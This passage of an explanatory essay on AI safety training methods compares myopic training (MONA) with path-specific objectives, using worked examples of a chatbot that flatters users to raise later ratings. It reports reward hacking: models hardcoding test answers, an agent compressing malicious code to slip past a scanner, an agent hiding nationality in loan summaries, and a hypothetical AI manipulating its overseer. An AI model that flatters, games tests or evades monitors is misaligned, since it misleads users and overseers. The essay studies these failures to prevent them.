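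In the earlier group of four three-turn conversations, two open with flattery. When each reply gets credit for the whole conversation, the flattering first replies have an advantage of +1. If the last rating in the two flattering conversations drops from 1.5 to 0.5, their totals fall from 3.6 to 2.6, below the 3.0 of the plain conversations, and the advantage of the flattering first replies changes to −1. If each rating counted only for its own reply, that advantage would be −1 in both cases.

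In this test, adding the same amount to every conversation's rating in a group changes nothing, because the method subtracts the group's mean. If the program rescales advantages across all turns in a batch, a changed rating can shift every advantage slightly even if no reply gets credit for it, so it is best to switch the rescaling off. A critic needs retraining on the altered ratings, because with $\lambda = 0$ and a fixed critic, a rating two turns later wouldn't change the first advantage, even in a system with a long horizon.

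The test can detect some routes only if the developer changes the raw ratings and reruns everything that depends on them, including the reward model and the choice of checkpoint. Even then, an overseer's forecast won't change, so the test would miss it. The test would also miss the pooled-data error that led some of Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners to cooperate, because that error didn't credit any action for a later reward.

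### What a short horizon gives up

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA could hardly have learned this "Move 37", because an overseer wouldn't have seen its value in advance. Filan was less sure, since expert players took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a strong amateur to measure how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expects such agents to get well beyond their overseers, because people can recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

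How much an agent loses from a short horizon depends on what counts as a step. Lindner describes ordinary training on single replies as already "kind of MONA", so a chatbot that learns this way loses little. Agents that work on long tasks lose more. He suggests letting such an agent work for an hour instead of a day before someone judges its approach. He thinks the step should be as long as possible without giving the model time to do catastrophic harm or start a plan that people can't reverse.

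MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step, and a longer step leaves more room for it. Even in the two-step programming task, models sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answers one by one. If a developer treated a ten-turn conversation as one step, training would again reward flattery at the start for its effect on later turns.

Approving every step also takes a lot of resources. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct it. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach a system to evade it. In their example, an agent learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner doesn't detect it.

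A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. The team constructs a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better long-term path also happens to look better at first. A myopic agent may likewise take the first step of a cheat if that step happens to look better at first.

### Myopic training and long-term thinking

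The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training needn't produce a system that thinks myopically. If the approval each action receives equals its true long-term value, an agent can score well by working out the long-term consequences of its actions, just as it would under ordinary training.

Ngo added that any approval function $M(s,a)$ has an equivalent in long-horizon training. If the reward is

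$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

then $M(s,a)$ is the long-term value of each action under the best policy, and the same behaviour is optimal in both kinds of training.

Suppose the approval for the flattering chatbot is the immediate rating and $\gamma = 0.9$. With an ordinary user, the equivalent reward is $1.0 - 0.9 \times 1.0 = 0.1$ for a plain answer and $0.6 - 0.9 \times 1.5 = -0.75$ for flattery. The formula subtracts the higher ratings that flattery will bring, which removes the incentive to flatter. But a developer has to know how each reply changes the user to write down this reward. Myopic training doesn't require that knowledge, so the equivalence is less useful in practice than it looks.

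Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, agreed that myopic training is unlikely to produce myopic thinking, and didn't count myopic thinking among the main benefits of such training. His argument for it was that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal if the agent maximises that reward over a long period. A small error in approval is much less likely to do so, because people wouldn't normally approve of the steps that such a plan requires.

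Ngo doubted that approval could be both this safe and useful. To train an agent that finds new strategies, the overseer has to predict where each action leads, and that prediction can mislead them. In Filan's retelling of Ngo's example, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest of the book, including propaganda for AI. They like the imagined book, so they approve the paragraph. Shah hoped that techniques such as debate between AI systems would keep overseers more capable than the agent, and that overseers could judge actions in ways other than estimating their consequences.

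Lindner answered that Ngo's example shows a manipulative strategy could score well, but not that training would find it, since each small change towards it would have to raise approval. Filan replied with the example of an AI that makes slightly intoxicating chemicals. If the overseer foresees feeling good and approving, every small increase in strength raises approval. Lindner accepted the story and attributed the problem to the way the outcome had been allowed to influence approval. The loan experiments fit his explanation, since the agent quickly learned to hide nationality when approval came from a later decision but didn't learn to when it came from a judgment of the summary alone.

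Carlsmith worries about goals that outlast the training episode, and he thinks longer episodes make them somewhat more likely because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences. He describes part of this intuition as very hazy.

Short episodes with forecast-based rewards may have a similar effect. Carlsmith notes that the evaluator's forecasts then determine how far ahead the model learns to look, whatever the length of the episode. The forecasts may also be too vague to distinguish a good long-term goal from a bad one. An evaluator might predict that a company will probably do well in three years but not whether it will harm others along the way. This is a reason for caution about MONA's approval rewards, though it applies less to a chatbot that learns only from users' immediate ratings.

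### Removing only the route through the user

Myopic training removes credit for every later effect of a reply, including harmless ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective approach that divides the world into *delicate* and *robust* parts. A part is delicate if a good outcome is hard to define and deliberate damage is easy, as with a person's political beliefs. Training then rewards the agent for all its effects on later reward except those that pass through the delicate parts.

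To compute this, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$, such as a plain answer, and estimate how the delicate state $Z$ would develop after it. They score each possible action $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})\,]$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have been after the default.

For the chatbot, let the delicate state be whether the user has been won over. After flattery, training still records the rating of 0.6 but scores later turns as if the user had not been won over. Over $n$ turns, flattery on the first turn earns $0.6 + (n-1)$ and plain answers earn $n$, so plain answers earn 0.4 more however long the conversation is.

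Now suppose the chatbot can ask a question that the user rates 0.8, and the information raises each later rating by 0.2. The gain comes from better answers to the same person, so it still counts, and asking raises the total rating once the conversation reaches three turns. A myopic chatbot would learn to ask only if an overseer's approval made up for the lower rating.

In the researchers' example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. When the person's position is the delicate state, the agent is scored as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. It still adapts to changes in the delicate state that it didn't cause, so if the person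 ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

They also applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as the delicate state. Interests drifted less than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. Interests still changed under the method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. As with myopic training, the agent can still influence the delicate state by accident.

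It also requires more from designers than myopic training does. They need a model of what affects what, some way to observe or estimate people's beliefs, and a forecast of how those beliefs would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish the effects they want to measure, but a simulator can. A chatbot developer would therefore depend on simulated users.

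The designers must also decide which parts of a person are delicate, and the agent still has an incentive to influence everything else. In the news simulation, the researchers left loyalty out of the delicate state because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. Their method had no appreciable effect on how fast users' loyalty changed.
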